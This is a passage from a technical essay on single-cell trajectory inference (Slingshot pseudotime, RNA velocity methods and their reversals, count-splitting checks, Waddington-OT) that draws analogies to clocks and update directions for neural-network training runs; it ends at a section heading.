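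In Slingshot, the user names the starting cluster, and every path from it to an end of the tree becomes a lineage. The user can also mark clusters known to be mature, which Slingshot keeps at the ends. For the olfactory tissue, Street and colleagues set the stem cells as the start and one type of support cell as an end. Slingshot recovered three lineages, and later experiments confirmed the order of the two splits.

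The second stage turns each lineage into a smooth curve. The software starts with straight lines through the cluster centres, finds the point on the line nearest each cell, and records how far that point is from the start of the line. It then fits a smooth curve that predicts the cells' positions from those distances, and repeats both steps with the new curve until it stops changing. A cell's pseudotime is its distance along the final curve.

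Curves that share a stem could give the same early cell very different pseudotimes if they were fitted separately. Slingshot therefore pulls the curves towards their average where they share many cells, and pulls less as the lineages diverge. A cell before the split belongs to both lineages and has nearly the same pseudotime in each, while a cell after it gets a weight for each lineage based on how close it lies to each curve. Slingshot can still miss a branch if it starts with too few clusters, or add a false one if it starts with too many.

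### Choosing the start

Street and colleagues note that all the methods they reviewed assume that a user can recognise the beginning. In *A robust and accurate single-cell data trajectory inference method using ensemble pseudotime*, Zhang, Tran and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence of what happens when a method cannot use a starting cell. On 15 data sets with a single known line of development, two such methods, TSCAN and SCORPIUS, had average correlations of −0.13 and −0.03 with the true stages. They conclude that these methods failed to find a meaningful order, but their results on individual data sets suggest that direction was a large part of the problem. On 4,029 human brain cells, TSCAN scored −0.76 and SCORPIUS 0.81, as expected if both had found much the same order but in opposite directions. Ignoring the signs raises the averages to 0.41 and 0.42. The averages would rise even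 if the orders were meaningless, but probably not by that much.

Biologists can often identify the starting cells from marker genes or the time of collection. When they can't, some choose a starting cell by rule. *Trajectory Inference with Cell–Cell Interactions (TICCI)* chooses the cell with the highest entropy score. *Tumor Immune Microenvironment Heterogeneity and Key Immunoregulatory Gene Expression in Lung Cancer* (2026) chooses the cell with the most active genes, which makes sense if immature cells keep more genes switched on. But Luecken and Theis warn that an unusually high gene count can mean that two cells shared a droplet, so this rule could choose a measurement error as the starting cell. The lung cancer study also pooled several immune lineages that do not descend from one another, and it describes its pseudotime as a descriptive ordering, not a validated trajectory.

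### Distance along a path is not time

Suppose that one gene's expression rises from 0 to 1 over nine hours and from 1 to 10 in the tenth hour. The path has length 10, and the first nine hours cover only 1 unit of it, so 90% of the real time takes up 10% of pseudotime. The midpoint of pseudotime, at expression 5, comes about 27 minutes into the last hour.

The choice of expression scale changes this result. Many analysts take logarithms of the counts, and with log(1 + x) in place of x, the slow nine hours take up 29 percent of the path instead of 10 percent. The cells keep their order, but whether a gene switches on "halfway through" development depends on the transformation.

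Haghverdi and colleagues aim to measure length along the path, which they call universal time. They also use the density of cells to infer something about how fast cells move along it. If cells enter the process at a steady rate and none divide or die, about 900 of 1,000 cells sampled in the example would fall in the first tenth of pseudotime. High density therefore marks stages where cells spend more time, and Haghverdi and colleagues found four such stages in early mouse blood development. However, density is also higher where cells divide often or are easier for the laboratory to capture, so it measures duration only if the analyst can rule out both.

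Tritschler and colleagues point out that even when cells are collected at several known times, pseudotime methods merge them onto one path and discard the time labels. An analyst can use the labels afterwards to check the order or to estimate how many hours each stretch of pseudotime represents.

### Cell cycle, batches and missing stages

Cell division changes the activity of many genes, sometimes more than development does. Suppose one axis measures maturity and another measures the stage of the cell cycle. An immature dividing cell at (0, 3) is three units from an immature resting cell at (0, 0), but only one unit from a more mature dividing cell at (1, 3). A method that orders cells by similarity will place the two dividing cells close together and the two immature cells far apart.

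Haghverdi and colleagues corrected for the cell cycle before they ordered 2,717 mouse stem cells. Such a correction is risky when cells stop dividing as they mature, because it can remove part of the process under study. *Oscillatory differentiation dynamics fundamentally restricts the resolution of pseudotime reconstruction algorithms* tests whether Slingshot can recover three lineages from simulated cells, and argues that other oscillations during development limit how finely pseudotime methods can separate stages.

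Batch effects are differences caused by processing groups of cells separately. If technicians process Monday's cells with one set of chemicals and Wednesday's with another, the expression of a gene that the second set detects better will appear to rise during development. Rescaling each cell's total count does not remove a shift in particular genes. More flexible corrections can remove it, but they cannot separate batch effects from developmental changes when all the early cells are in one batch and all the late cells are in the other. Processing some cells from each day in the same batch avoids this problem.

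Missing intermediate stages are harder to notice, because a minimum spanning tree always connects everything. If the sample lacks the cells between a stem cell and a neuron, the tree attaches the neurons to whichever cluster is nearest, and the resulting path can look as continuous as a real one. Some newer methods leave the gap open. For example, the version of diffusion pseudotime in *TICCI* assigns an infinite distance to cells in disconnected groups. This avoids a false link but leaves those cells outside the order. In one of the data sets of Zhang and colleagues, a method of this kind broke a single tree into four pieces, so most cells had no pseudotime.

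A gap in the data may mean that cells cross it quickly, that the laboratory lost the fragile cells in between, or that no cell crosses it. More frequent sampling helps in the first case. Tritschler and colleagues cite a zebrafish embryo study that took samples every two to four hours and a mouse pancreas study that took them 48 hours apart. Researchers can also enrich a sample for a rare cell type, but this changes the densities that would otherwise suggest how long each stage lasts.

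### Six clocks for a training run

Training runs, like cells, develop at different speeds. If two networks passed through exactly the same states, but one did so twice as fast, comparing them at equal step numbers would show differences throughout training.

In this invented example, a language model learns to close brackets correctly. Run A uses batches of 1 million tokens and run B uses batches of 4 million. The table shows the readings of six clocks when each run acquires the skill.

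| Clock | Run A | Run B | Which run learns it earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 4,000 | 2,000 | B |
| Tokens processed | 4 billion | 8 billion | A |
| Logarithm of steps (base 2) | 12.0 | 11.0 | B |
| Loss | 3.0 | 2.8 | A |
| Steps since general accuracy first passed 30% | 500 | 800 | A |
| Distance travelled in weight space | 50 | 30 | B |

All six answers are correct because they answer different questions. Training can be measured in steps, which are the number of updates, or in tokens, which are the amount of data. The two measures agree if the batch size is the same, as it is throughout the Pythia series, but neither accounts for a higher learning rate or a larger network that learns more from each batch.

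The log clock keeps checkpoints in the same order as step number but changes the spacing between them. On this clock, the first 512 of a Pythia run's 143,000 steps take up more than half of the run's length. The log clock is useful when one run is slower than another by a constant factor, because doubling every step number shifts the whole curve by one unit without changing its shape.

Using loss as the clock compares runs at equal performance, which removes most differences in speed. In the example, run A closes brackets at a stage when it still predicts text less well overall. But two networks with the same loss can have different abilities, and a loss clock almost stops on a plateau even if the network is still changing internally. Loss values are also comparable only if both runs use the same test data and tokenization.

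An accuracy threshold is simple to explain but fails when a run crosses it more than once. Suppose a run scores 45, 52, 47, 49, 55 and 58 percent at steps 1,000 to 6,000. It first passes 50 percent before step 2,000, falls back below it, and passes it again between steps 4,000 and 5,000. A second run rises steadily and passes 50 percent at step 3,000, which is after the first run's first crossing but before its last, so the order of the two runs depends on which crossing is used. On a test of 100 questions, a net loss of five correct answers would cause this dip. Researchers can smooth the scores or require several checkpoints in a row above the threshold, but each method gives a different crossing time, so they need to choose one before looking at the results.

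Distance travelled in weight space is the closest counterpart of pseudotime, since both measure length along a path. It shares pseudotime's weakness as a measure of time and has others. If a weight moves from 0 to 3 and back to 1, it travels 3 + 2 = 5 units but ends only 1 unit from where it began, so researchers must say whether they mean the length of the path or the distance from the start. Path length measured from saved checkpoints also leaves out any back-and-forth movement between them, so a run with more checkpoints appears to have travelled farther. In many networks, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it leaves every output unchanged, so distances in weight space can differ between networks that behave identically.

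### A clock based on predictions

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) built a clock from networks' predictions in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. Image classifiers with different architectures have weights in unrelated spaces, but their predictions can be compared because they all assign probabilities to the same labels. With N images and C possible labels, a network's predictions form a point in a space of N(C − 1) dimensions, called the **prediction space**. This space has 450,000 dimensions for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten labels.

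Two points in this space serve as landmarks. "Ignorance" gives every label the probability 1/C, and "truth" gives the correct label of every image the probability 1. The square roots of an image's label probabilities always form a vector of length 1, so each image's prediction lies on a sphere. The shortest route from ignorance to truth, the geodesic, follows an arc on each of these spheres. If P^α is the point a fraction α of the way along, the **progress** of a network with predictions P is

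s = the α between 0 and 1 that minimises d(P, P^α),

where d is the angle between the two predictions, averaged over all images.

With one image and two labels, ignorance is 45 degrees from truth. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.75 is 30 degrees from truth, so its progress is one third. At a probability of 0.9, progress is 0.59, and at 0.99 it is 0.87.

Mao and colleagues calculated the progress of every checkpoint, filled the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints with arcs, and compared runs at equal progress. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, including fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and vision transformers. The configurations also varied in optimizer (two forms of gradient descent, and Adam), learning rate, batch size, regularization, data augmentation and initial weights. About 70 checkpoints per run gave 151,407 sets of predictions.

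Three dimensions captured 76 percent of the structure in the distances between these points, and 50 captured 98 percent. Mao and colleagues conclude that the networks train along the same low-dimensional surface, or manifold. The paths differed most clearly by architecture, and less by optimizer and other settings. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but made more progress per step. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path.

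Comparing runs at equal progress guarantees some similarity because it removes differences in speed. But it fixes only one of 450,000 dimensions, so the closeness of the paths is a real finding. That finding does not extend to the weights. When Mao and colleagues examined runs that differed only in their initial weights, no small set of directions in weight space described them all.

The common path differed from the geodesic, along which a network would learn every image at the same rate. Real networks appear to learn easy images first and confusing ones late. Some runs also strayed from the common path. About 1,500 points had the same 90 percent error as guessing but lay far from ignorance, because those networks did not give each label an equal chance. More than half of these networks eventually reached zero error.

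Progress was closely related to training error (R² = 0.95) and test error (R² = 0.88), and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training error would have worked about as well for aligning checkpoints. Late in training, however, networks with equally low error differed in progress. One convolutional architecture had made much less progress than the others and the large residual network had made more, so comparisons between architectures at that stage depend on the choice of clock.

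The definition can also overstate progress. Suppose a network has learned 60 percent of the images perfectly and still guesses uniformly on the rest. Each increase in α moves P^α closer to the network's predictions on the 60 percent and away from those on the 40 percent by the same angle. The average angle is therefore smallest at α = 1, and the clock would read "finished" with 40 percent of the images unlearned. The clock's strong relationship with error suggests that real runs seldom come near this extreme. Filling gaps between checkpoints also works cleanly only if progress keeps rising, because a run that slips back passes the same reading twice. An accuracy threshold has the same problem.

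Mao and colleagues also trained two residual networks and a vision transformer on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 labels, which gave them 792 checkpoints. Three dimensions captured nearly 84 percent of the structure. When the runs ended, progress was about 0.9 and the networks still misclassified roughly 16 to 23 percent of their training images, which is normal for ImageNet. Training can therefore end before progress reaches 1, the value that marks a perfect fit to the labels.

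Because ignorance and truth are fixed in advance, adding a new run does not change the progress of earlier ones. Most pseudotime methods lack this advantage because new cells can change the tree. In *Single-cell trajectories reconstruction, exploration and mapping of omics data with STREAM*, Chen, Albergante and colleagues (2019) address this by placing new cells on a fixed reference path. They built the path from normal mouse blood cells, then added cells that lacked one of two regulatory genes. These landed mostly on the branches that experiments had predicted. Cells that lacked both genes landed about equally on an intermediate branch and on two branches that lead to mature cell types, although experiments had found that such cells rarely mature into either type. A fixed reference assigns every new cell a position, even if the cell is not following the reference path.

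The progress clock would need a different endpoint for language models. Each image in these collections has one correct label, but an unfinished sentence usually has several reasonable next words. Even a model that predicted those words with exactly the right probabilities would not reach the "truth" endpoint, which gives all the probability to the word that came next.

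## Can a single snapshot show which way a cell is heading?

Pseudotime orders cells by similarity, but the user usually has to say which end comes first. **RNA velocity** uses sequencing data to estimate the direction of change. A cell makes each RNA molecule in a raw form and then finishes it, so when a gene's activity changes, the amount of raw RNA changes first. The method uses the amounts of both forms to estimate how fast each gene's finished RNA is rising or falling in each cell. *RNA velocity of single cells* (La Manno, Soldatov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method.

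Newly made RNA contains introns, stretches that the cell removes by splicing. Single-cell protocols are designed to capture spliced RNA, but the DNA primers they use also bind to sites inside introns. La Manno and colleagues found intron sequence in 15 to 25 percent of the reads from common protocols. They also examined mouse liver over 24 hours, because many of its genes follow a daily rhythm. The unspliced RNA at each time point was consistently more similar to the spliced RNA from the next time point than to the spliced RNA from the same one.

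### Two equations for one gene

Let u be the number of unspliced molecules of one gene in a cell, and s the number of spliced ones. The cell makes new molecules at rate α, splices each unspliced molecule at rate β and destroys each spliced molecule at rate γ:

du/dt = α − βu

ds/dt = βu − γs

The second line is the gene's RNA velocity. Repeating the calculation for every gene gives the cell an arrow with one component per gene.

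Suppose a cell has 20 unspliced (u) and 40 spliced (s) RNA molecules from a gene, and the splicing rate β is 1 per hour, so it produces 20 spliced molecules per hour. If the degradation rate γ is 0.25 per hour, it destroys 10 per hour and the velocity is +10. If γ is 0.6, it destroys 24 per hour and the velocity is −4. The velocity changes sign at γ = 0.5, so an error in γ can reverse the inferred direction with the same counts.

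The rates must therefore be estimated, and the delay between the two forms makes this possible. Suppose the same gene, with γ = 0.25, switches on from zero at α = 20. Its levels will eventually reach u = 20 and s = 80. After one hour, u has reached 63 percent of its final level, but s has reached only 8 percent. If the gene switches off after reaching these levels, u falls by 63 percent in the first hour and s by 8 percent. For the same amount of spliced RNA, a gene has more unspliced RNA than it would at equilibrium while its expression is rising, and less while it is falling.

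This method avoids some of the limits on what snapshots determine by adding a second measurement from each cell and an assumption about how the two measurements are related. It still does not determine the absolute speed of the process. If α, β and γ are all ten times as large, a gene passes through the same pairs of u and s ten times as fast. We cannot distinguish these two cases using counts from one snapshot, just as we could not distinguish the slow and fast processes with the same equilibrium.

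### Two ways to fit the rates

At equilibrium ds/dt is zero, so u/s = γ/β. On a plot with s on the horizontal axis and u on the vertical axis, cells at equilibrium lie on a line through the origin with that slope. Cells above the line are gaining spliced RNA and cells below it are losing it. Velocyto, the software of La Manno and colleagues, fits the line to the cells with the most extreme expression, on the assumption that these have had time to reach equilibrium. According to *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis*, the usual implementation uses cells in the top or bottom 5 percent of expression.

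That assumption fails if the sample ends too early. Suppose the gene in the example switched on no more than four hours before sequencing. The most advanced cells would then have about 19.6 unspliced and 41.2 spliced molecules, so the line through them would have a slope of 0.48 instead of 0.25. The software would classify these cells as at rest, although each is gaining about nine molecules per hour. A single line also fails when the true slope differs between cell types. Across mouse tissues, La Manno and colleagues found distinct slopes for 11 percent of genes.

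The line gives only the ratio γ/β, so velocyto sets β to 1 for every gene. This changes the direction of the arrow as well as its length. If two genes both have u − (γ/β)s = 10, but their splicing rates are 1 and 0.1, their true velocities are 10 and 1. Velocyto computes 10 for both, which turns the arrow by about 39 degrees.

*Generalizing RNA Velocity to Transient Cell States Through Dynamical Modeling* introduced scVelo, which does not need settled cells or a common splicing rate. It fits the whole curve that a gene traces as it switches on and off. The software alternates between assigning each cell a position in time along the current curve and adjusting the rates so that the curve passes closer to the cells. This yields separate values for the splicing rate β and the degradation rate γ, though still on an arbitrary time scale. But scVelo assumes that β and γ never change. It also assumes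 that the gene switches on once, is transcribed at a constant rate while on, and switches off once.

### From counts to arrows

An RNA velocity analysis begins by sorting sequencing reads into spliced and unspliced. Gorin, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *RNA velocity unraveled*, point out that an average human transcript has four to seven introns. Many molecules are therefore partly spliced, but the software has only two classes for them. Counting programs treat spliced molecules alike but use different rules for unspliced ones. *Accurate quantification of spliced and unspliced transcripts for single-cell RNA sequencing* compared four such programs. Their counts gave very similar velocities when sequencing started from the tail end of the RNA. When it started from the other end, velocyto's counts gave considerably different velocities from the rest.

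The counts are sparse, so the software next replaces each cell's values with an average over its nearest neighbours. scVelo uses 30 neighbours by default, while La Manno and colleagues used between 5 and 550. Averaging assumes that neighbours are at the same point in the same process, but the software usually chooses them by spliced RNA alone. In the example, a cell four hours after the gene switched on has nearly as much spliced RNA as a cell four hours after it switched off. Averaging equal numbers of these cells gives u = 10 and s = 40, and so a velocity of zero, although every cell is changing quickly. Other genes will often distinguish the two groups, but noise makes that harder.

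The software then fits each gene separately and drops those the model fits poorly. As Gorin and colleagues stress, this step does not require the fits to place a cell at the same point in development. One gene's fit may place it at the start and another's near the end.

Finally, the software draws the result on an embedding, a two-dimensional map of the cells. Popular maps such as UMAP have no simple formula for where a cell's predicted future state belongs, so most programs build the arrow from the positions of other cells:

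arrow of cell i = Σ w_ij (E_j − E_i),

where E_j is the position of cell j on the map. The weight w_ij is larger if the difference in expression between cells i and j points in nearly the same direction as the velocity of cell i. This assumes that the sample contains the state that the cell is moving towards. The usual weights also depend only on direction, so the length of the velocity drops out. Most programs then average neighbouring arrows again to make the picture legible.

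### Smooth arrows, wrong directions

Gorin and colleagues ran velocyto and scVelo on 1,720 cells from the human embryonic forebrain. In this tissue, stem cells called radial glia become neuroblasts and then neurons. Velocyto's arrows followed that order, but scVelo's arrows reversed it, although scVelo makes fewer assumptions about equilibrium.

They then varied the number of neighbours in velocyto. This changed the fitted ratio γ/β, and no choice stood out as best. The fraction of cells in which a gene's expression appeared to be rising was more stable. They also tried keeping only the sign of each gene's velocity. The arrows on the map were nearly as good as before, which suggests that they depend little on the quantitative estimates.

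The mapping step can produce misleading arrows even when the velocities stay fixed. In a data set from the developing mouse pancreas, pre-endocrine cells turn into several types of hormone-producing cell, and their arrows usually point towards beta cells. If an analyst deletes the beta cells from the map but keeps every other cell's velocity the same, the pre-endocrine cells' arrows turn towards alpha cells. This happens because the arrows are built from other cells' positions, so they can only point towards cells in the sample. If a fragile cell type were lost in the laboratory, the map would show its precursors heading towards something else.

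Simulations, where the true velocities are known, show that the usual arrows on a map preserve a velocity's direction but not its speed. One comparison used 500 cells, ten genes and very little noise to test these arrows against a direct linear projection of the velocities onto principal components. The directions agreed closely, with a median cosine of 0.984 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction). The lengths of the linear projections had a correlation of 0.9 with the true speeds, but the lengths of the usual arrows had no meaningful relationship with them, so a long arrow on such a map is not evidence that a cell is changing quickly.

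With five times as much noise, the simulated cells formed a round cloud instead of a path. scVelo still drew a smooth flow across the cloud, even though more than half of the arrows pointed in badly wrong directions. Giving scVelo the cells' original neighbours, from before the noise was added, corrected much of the error, mostly through the averaging of counts. A smooth flow is therefore poor evidence that the arrows are right, because the software produces smoothness by averaging.

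Similar maps from different fits are also weak evidence that the inferred directions are right. On data from dividing human cells, the equilibrium and dynamical fits give similar maps, but for a typical gene they disagree in 30 percent of cells about whether its RNA is rising or falling. The dynamical fit gets most directions right on these data. However, the cell cycle is a favourable case for RNA velocity because the RNA of many of its genes both rises and falls within the sample, whereas in many other tissues a gene's RNA only rises or only falls.

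The methods also disagree about individual genes. In *Challenges and progress in RNA velocity*, Ancheta, Dorman and colleagues (2026) applied five methods to the pancreas data and listed the 100 genes that each method associated most closely with becoming a beta cell. Only *Pdx1* appeared in all five lists. This overlap makes sense because *Pdx1* is a well-known master regulator of beta cells, but researchers could identify it without RNA velocity.

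### Genes whose transcription rate jumps

Red blood cells in the mouse embryo reveal a weakness of the equations, because a set of genes suddenly increases its transcription rate partway through the cells' maturation. *Coordinated changes in gene expression kinetics underlie both mouse and human erythroid* reports that this boost is missing in cells without a working *Gata1* gene, a regulator of blood development. Preliminary modelling in the paper suggests that the boost comes from a change in transcription, not in splicing or degradation.

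A jump of this kind in α can reverse a cell's velocity arrow. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.25 and α starts at 4. A cell with u = 4 and s = 13 is gaining 0.75 spliced molecules per hour. Then α jumps to 24. Four hours later, the most advanced cells have about 23.6 unspliced and 57 spliced molecules. A line from the origin through them has slope 0.41, which gives the earlier cell an estimated velocity of 4 − 0.41 × 13, or about −1.3. The cell therefore appears to be losing spliced RNA when it is gaining it. scVelo can make the same mistake because its curve has only one "on" rate, so it can place early cells on the falling part of the curve.

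In *TIVelo*, Ge, Miao and colleagues (2025) separated the genes with jumps from those without in the mouse data. When scVelo used the genes without jumps, its arrows ran correctly from blood progenitors to red blood cells. The whole flow ran backwards when it used only the genes with jumps, and also when it used both sets together.

### Making the genes agree

One method, *UniTVelo*, gives each cell a single position in time that all its genes share, so genes cannot place the same cell at opposite ends of development. It corrected the direction in about 9,000 mouse and 30,000 human cells of the red blood lineage. But if the shared time is reversed, every gene's arrow is reversed too, as happened in the zebrafish data of Ancheta and colleagues. UniTVelo's arrows there pointed from mature cells to their progenitors, even though they were among the smoothest of the five methods.

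Aivazidis, Memi and colleagues (2025), in *Cell2fate infers RNA velocity modules to improve cell fate prediction*, change the assumption that fails in red blood cells. They write a gene's transcription rate as a sum of contributions from several modules, groups of genes that switch on and off together. While module m is on, its contribution α_m moves towards a target:

dα_m/dt = λ(target − α_m).

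Here λ sets how quickly the rate reaches its target, which is zero when the module is off. The rate of a gene in two modules can therefore rise first to 4 and later to 24. Because all genes share the switching times, the model needs far fewer parameters than one that fits a separate sequence of steps to every gene.

Aivazidis and colleagues compared ten methods on five data sets, scoring how well the arrows at the boundaries between cell types matched known transitions. Cell2fate had the best average score and got the overall direction right in all five data sets. Only one other method had no reversals. Cell2fate also estimates its own uncertainty, which was high for mature human blood cells that should show no common direction. It assumes that each gene's splicing and degradation rates are constant, so it corrects for jumps in the transcription rate but not in the other two rates.

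TIVelo, a method by Ge and colleagues, determines the direction of whole clusters before that of individual cells. It orders the cells along a main path by diffusion pseudotime. For each gene, it scores whether unspliced RNA rises and falls before spliced RNA in short stretches of the path. If the average score is negative, it reverses the path. In mouse brain data, the score correctly oriented the path from progenitors to mature neurons, whereas several other methods showed mature neurons turning back into immature ones.

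This approach does not require constant rates or a full switching cycle, and it pools weak evidence from many genes. However, its final step makes each cell's velocity point towards neighbours further along the chosen path. The cells' arrows therefore agree because of the method, and they add no independent evidence for the direction. An error in the clusters or the pseudotime carries over to every arrow.

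To preserve speed during mapping, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphVelo allows for accurate inference of multimodal velocities and molecular mechanisms*, choose weights so that the weighted steps towards a cell's neighbours add up to its velocity in gene space, in both direction and length. They then apply the same weights to the steps on the map. In simulations, this preserved speed on principal components but was less successful on UMAP, which distorts local distances. The method cannot give a speed per hour if the original estimate lacked one.

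### Measuring new RNA

An experiment can replace some of these assumptions. In metabolic labelling, researchers feed living cells a modified building block of RNA for a known time, and sequencing then distinguishes the molecules made during that time from older ones. If a gene's RNA level is steady, the new fraction after time T is

k = 1 − e^(−γT), so γ = −ln(1 − k)/T.

If half of a gene's RNA is new after two hours of labelling, its degradation rate γ is about 0.35 per hour and its half-life is two hours. Labelling therefore gives the rate in real time units, which a snapshot of spliced and unspliced counts does not.

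Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Transcriptomic Vector Fields of Single Cells*, labelled new RNA in human blood stem cells as they matured, then inferred the cells' direction from both splicing and labelling data. Every splicing-based method they tried showed mature cells turning back into progenitors, whereas the arrows based on labelled RNA pointed in the established direction. One reason can be seen in *PF4*, a gene that marks the precursors of platelets. Sequencing had missed most of its unspliced RNA, and its transcription rate rose rapidly, so most cells appeared to be shutting the gene down. Labelling captured new *PF4* molecules whether or not they contained introns, and the estimated velocity became positive.

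The team also nearly corrected the splicing-based arrows by removing genes that conflicted with the known lineage. Only 43 reliable genes remained, and because this method required knowing the lineage in advance, it could not have revealed a new one.

Qiu and colleagues also used labelled data to test velocyto's assumption that all genes share one splicing rate, β. If that were true, γ/β would be proportional to the degradation rate γ, but they found no apparent correlation between the two in mouse and human cells. Degradation rates varied widely, with half-lives from 14 minutes for one mouse gene to 18.6 hours for another. Labelling can't be used on frozen tissue or most patient samples, because cells must be alive to take up the label.

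### Splitting the counts to test the arrows

None of these repairs measures how much noise has affected a particular result. An analyst can't check by sequencing the same cells again. In *Quantifying stability via count splitting to guide model selection in RNA velocity*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) imitate a second measurement by randomly dividing each count between two data sets. If a cell has ten molecules of a gene, one data set might get six and the other four.

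Tossing a fair coin for each molecule would split the counts into two independent halves if counts varied only by chance, as in a Poisson distribution. Real counts vary more, so the method first draws a bias for the coin, which tends to be larger for genes with more excess variation. The two halves are independent if the counts follow a negative binomial distribution and the excess variation is estimated correctly. In practice, Li and colleagues found the halves nearly uncorrelated.

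The analyst runs the complete velocity method on each half and obtains two velocities, v₁ and v₂, for every cell. Their cosine is the cell's **replicate coherence**:

θ = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖).

The cosine similarity of the two arrows is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The calculation uses all the genes, so distortions of the map do not affect it.

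Li and colleagues tested five methods on 9,815 cells of the mouse red blood lineage. Three found the right direction, but scVelo and the standard version of VeloVI, a related method, reversed it. The older confidence score, which compares each cell's arrow with those of its neighbours, was close to 1 for scVelo and so failed to flag the error. The two reversed methods had much lower replicate coherence than the other three, with medians as low as 0.5. scVelo produced a surprisingly reasonable flow from one half of the data and a disorganised one from the other.

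An inferred direction can have high replicate coherence and still be wrong. A program that gave every cell the same fixed arrow would score 1. A gene whose transcription rate jumps will jump in both halves of the data, and a strong enough signal could produce the same reversed arrow twice. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing genes relevant to the process with similar genes that are not. If both sets have equally high coherence, a plausible flow may have little to do with development.

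### The next update of a network

Anyone who has a neural network's weights, optimizer state, training settings and next batch of data can compute its next update exactly, apart from rounding differences. The update gives both the direction in which the weights will move and their speed per training step. Computing it doesn't require comparing the network with similar ones, assuming equilibrium or fitting rates.

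The same information gives the immediate change in any smooth measure of behaviour f, such as the log-probability that a model assigns to a correct closing bracket. For a small update Δw,

Δf ≈ ∇f · Δw.

If a function f has gradient (3, −1) with respect to two of a network's weights, and a training update changes those weights by (0.01, 0.02), f rises by about 0.01. This predicted change is the closest counterpart to one gene's velocity, and running the updated network shows directly whether the prediction is right.

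The answer is no longer exact if a checkpoint contains only weights. With Adam at common settings, let g be the gradient of the loss for one weight on the next batch, m the running mean of past gradients and q their running mean square. Late in training, the update is approximately

m′ = 0.9m + 0.1g, q′ = 0.999q + 0.001g², Δw = −η m′/√q′.

Suppose m is −0.5 and g is +1. Then m′ is −0.35 and the weight rises, although the current batch alone would push it down. If a researcher lacks m and q and restarts Adam from zero, the weight falls by η instead, because Adam corrects for its empty averages at the first step, which makes the update −η g/|g|. The missing m reverses the inferred direction, as the missing γ did in the worked example for a cell. The restart also moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by nearly the same amount, so the first update shows little about the gradients beyond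 their signs.

A researcher who knows the data order can recover part of the missing optimizer state by computing gradients on the preceding batches at the saved weights. Fifty batches are enough for m, because older gradients contribute only about 0.5 percent of its weight. The average q needs several thousand batches, and the real weights may have changed too much over that many steps for the approximation to hold. Without the data order, a researcher can still average gradients over many similar batches to estimate which way the loss slopes on average, but can't recover the actual next update. One reason to leave the optimizer state out of a release is its size, since Adam keeps two extra numbers for every weight.

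Even if the next update is known exactly, it can be a poor guide to where training goes, partly because it depends on which batch is chosen. Suppose a weight's average gradient is 0.01 and the gradient varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.1. If that variation is normally distributed, a single update under plain gradient descent moves the weight in the same direction as the average update only about 54 percent of the time. If the average gradient stayed the same for 10,000 steps, it would add up to 100 and the noise to about 10, so the direction would become clear.

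Even without noise, a single training update can point in a different direction from the long-run movement. Suppose gradient descent starts at x = 0.1 and y = 1, with loss L = 50x² + y²/2 and a learning rate of 0.019. The first update changes x by −0.19 and y by −0.019, so it points ten times as far along x as along y. But x then oscillates around zero with shrinking swings, while y falls steadily. After 100 updates, x has changed by −0.1 and y by −0.85, so the long-run movement is mostly along y.

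RNA velocity has a similar limit, because a straight-line extrapolation diverges from a curved path. La Manno and colleagues estimated that they could extrapolate 2.5 to 3.8 hours ahead for developing cells of the mouse adrenal gland. However, the direction estimated for a cell may be wrong from the start, whereas a fully documented checkpoint gives the correct direction for one step.

Drawing the arrow on a map of checkpoints would bring back the errors of the cell maps. If a program built each arrow from the positions of nearby checkpoints, the arrow could point only towards networks already saved. A run entering a region with no saved checkpoints would appear to turn towards an old run, and deleting one run from the map could change the other runs' arrows. A linear projection avoids this but shows only the part of the update that lies in the plotted plane. An update of length 1 with a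 component of 0.1 in that plane would look like a small, definite step, although 99 percent of its squared length would be hidden.

A safer check is to compare the computed update with the actual displacement to the next checkpoint, using the cosine over all the weights. Two random directions in a million dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.001. A cosine of 0.05 would therefore indicate a real relationship, even though the update and the displacement would still be about 87 degrees apart.

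## How does Waddington-OT connect cells measured at different times?

RNA velocity estimates direction within a single sample. With samples from several days, researchers can instead estimate which cells on one day gave rise to which cells on the next. Snapshots alone don't determine this coupling, so Waddington-OT, which Geoffrey Schiebinger, Jian Shu and colleagues published in 2019, estimates it by assuming that cells change as little as possible between samples.

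### The cheapest way to move a population

The "OT" stands for **optimal transport**. As Bender recounts in *New type of map connects the dots in cellular reprogramming*, the French mathematician Gaspard Monge first studied the problem in the 1780s, to find the most efficient way for soldiers to move earth when building fortifications. Suppose pile i holds an amount a_i of earth, hole j needs an amount b_j, and moving one unit from i to j costs c_ij. A transport plan is a table of amounts π_ij, none of them negative, whose rows add up to the a_i and whose columns add up to the b_j. The optimal plan has the lowest total cost,

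Σ c_ij π_ij.

For cells, the piles are the early cells, the holes are the late cells, and the plan is a coupling.

Suppose one gene's activity is 0 in one early cell and 10 in another, and 1 and 9 in two late cells. Pairing 0 with 1 and 10 with 9 gives a total squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2, while pairing 0 with 9 and 10 with 1 gives 81 + 81 = 162. If optimal transport minimizes this total, it chooses the first pairing. That choice is wrong if the cell that started at 0 actually rose to 9 and the other fell to 1. The large difference between the totals is evidence against this only if cells tend to make small changes in gene activity.

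Squaring the distance favours many small changes over a few large ones. Suppose cells at 0 and 1 become cells at 1 and 2. Each cell may have moved one unit, or one may have stayed at 1 while the other moved from 0 to 2. The total distance is 2 in both cases, but the squared distances add up to 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so minimizing their sum gives the first.

Sampling more often can prevent false pairings, but not always. Suppose the two cells in the first example cross at constant speed, and researchers take a sample after every tenth of the journey. Halfway through, the cells are at 4.5 and 5.5, and in the next sample they are at 5.4 and 4.6. Optimal transport pairs 4.5 with 4.6 and swaps the cells' identities. If the cells also always differ by three units in a second gene, the total squared distance is about 18 for the false pairing and about 1.6 for the true one, so the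 method follows both cells correctly. Frequent sampling works as long as cells with different histories still differ in some measured gene when their paths come close.

### Unequal growth

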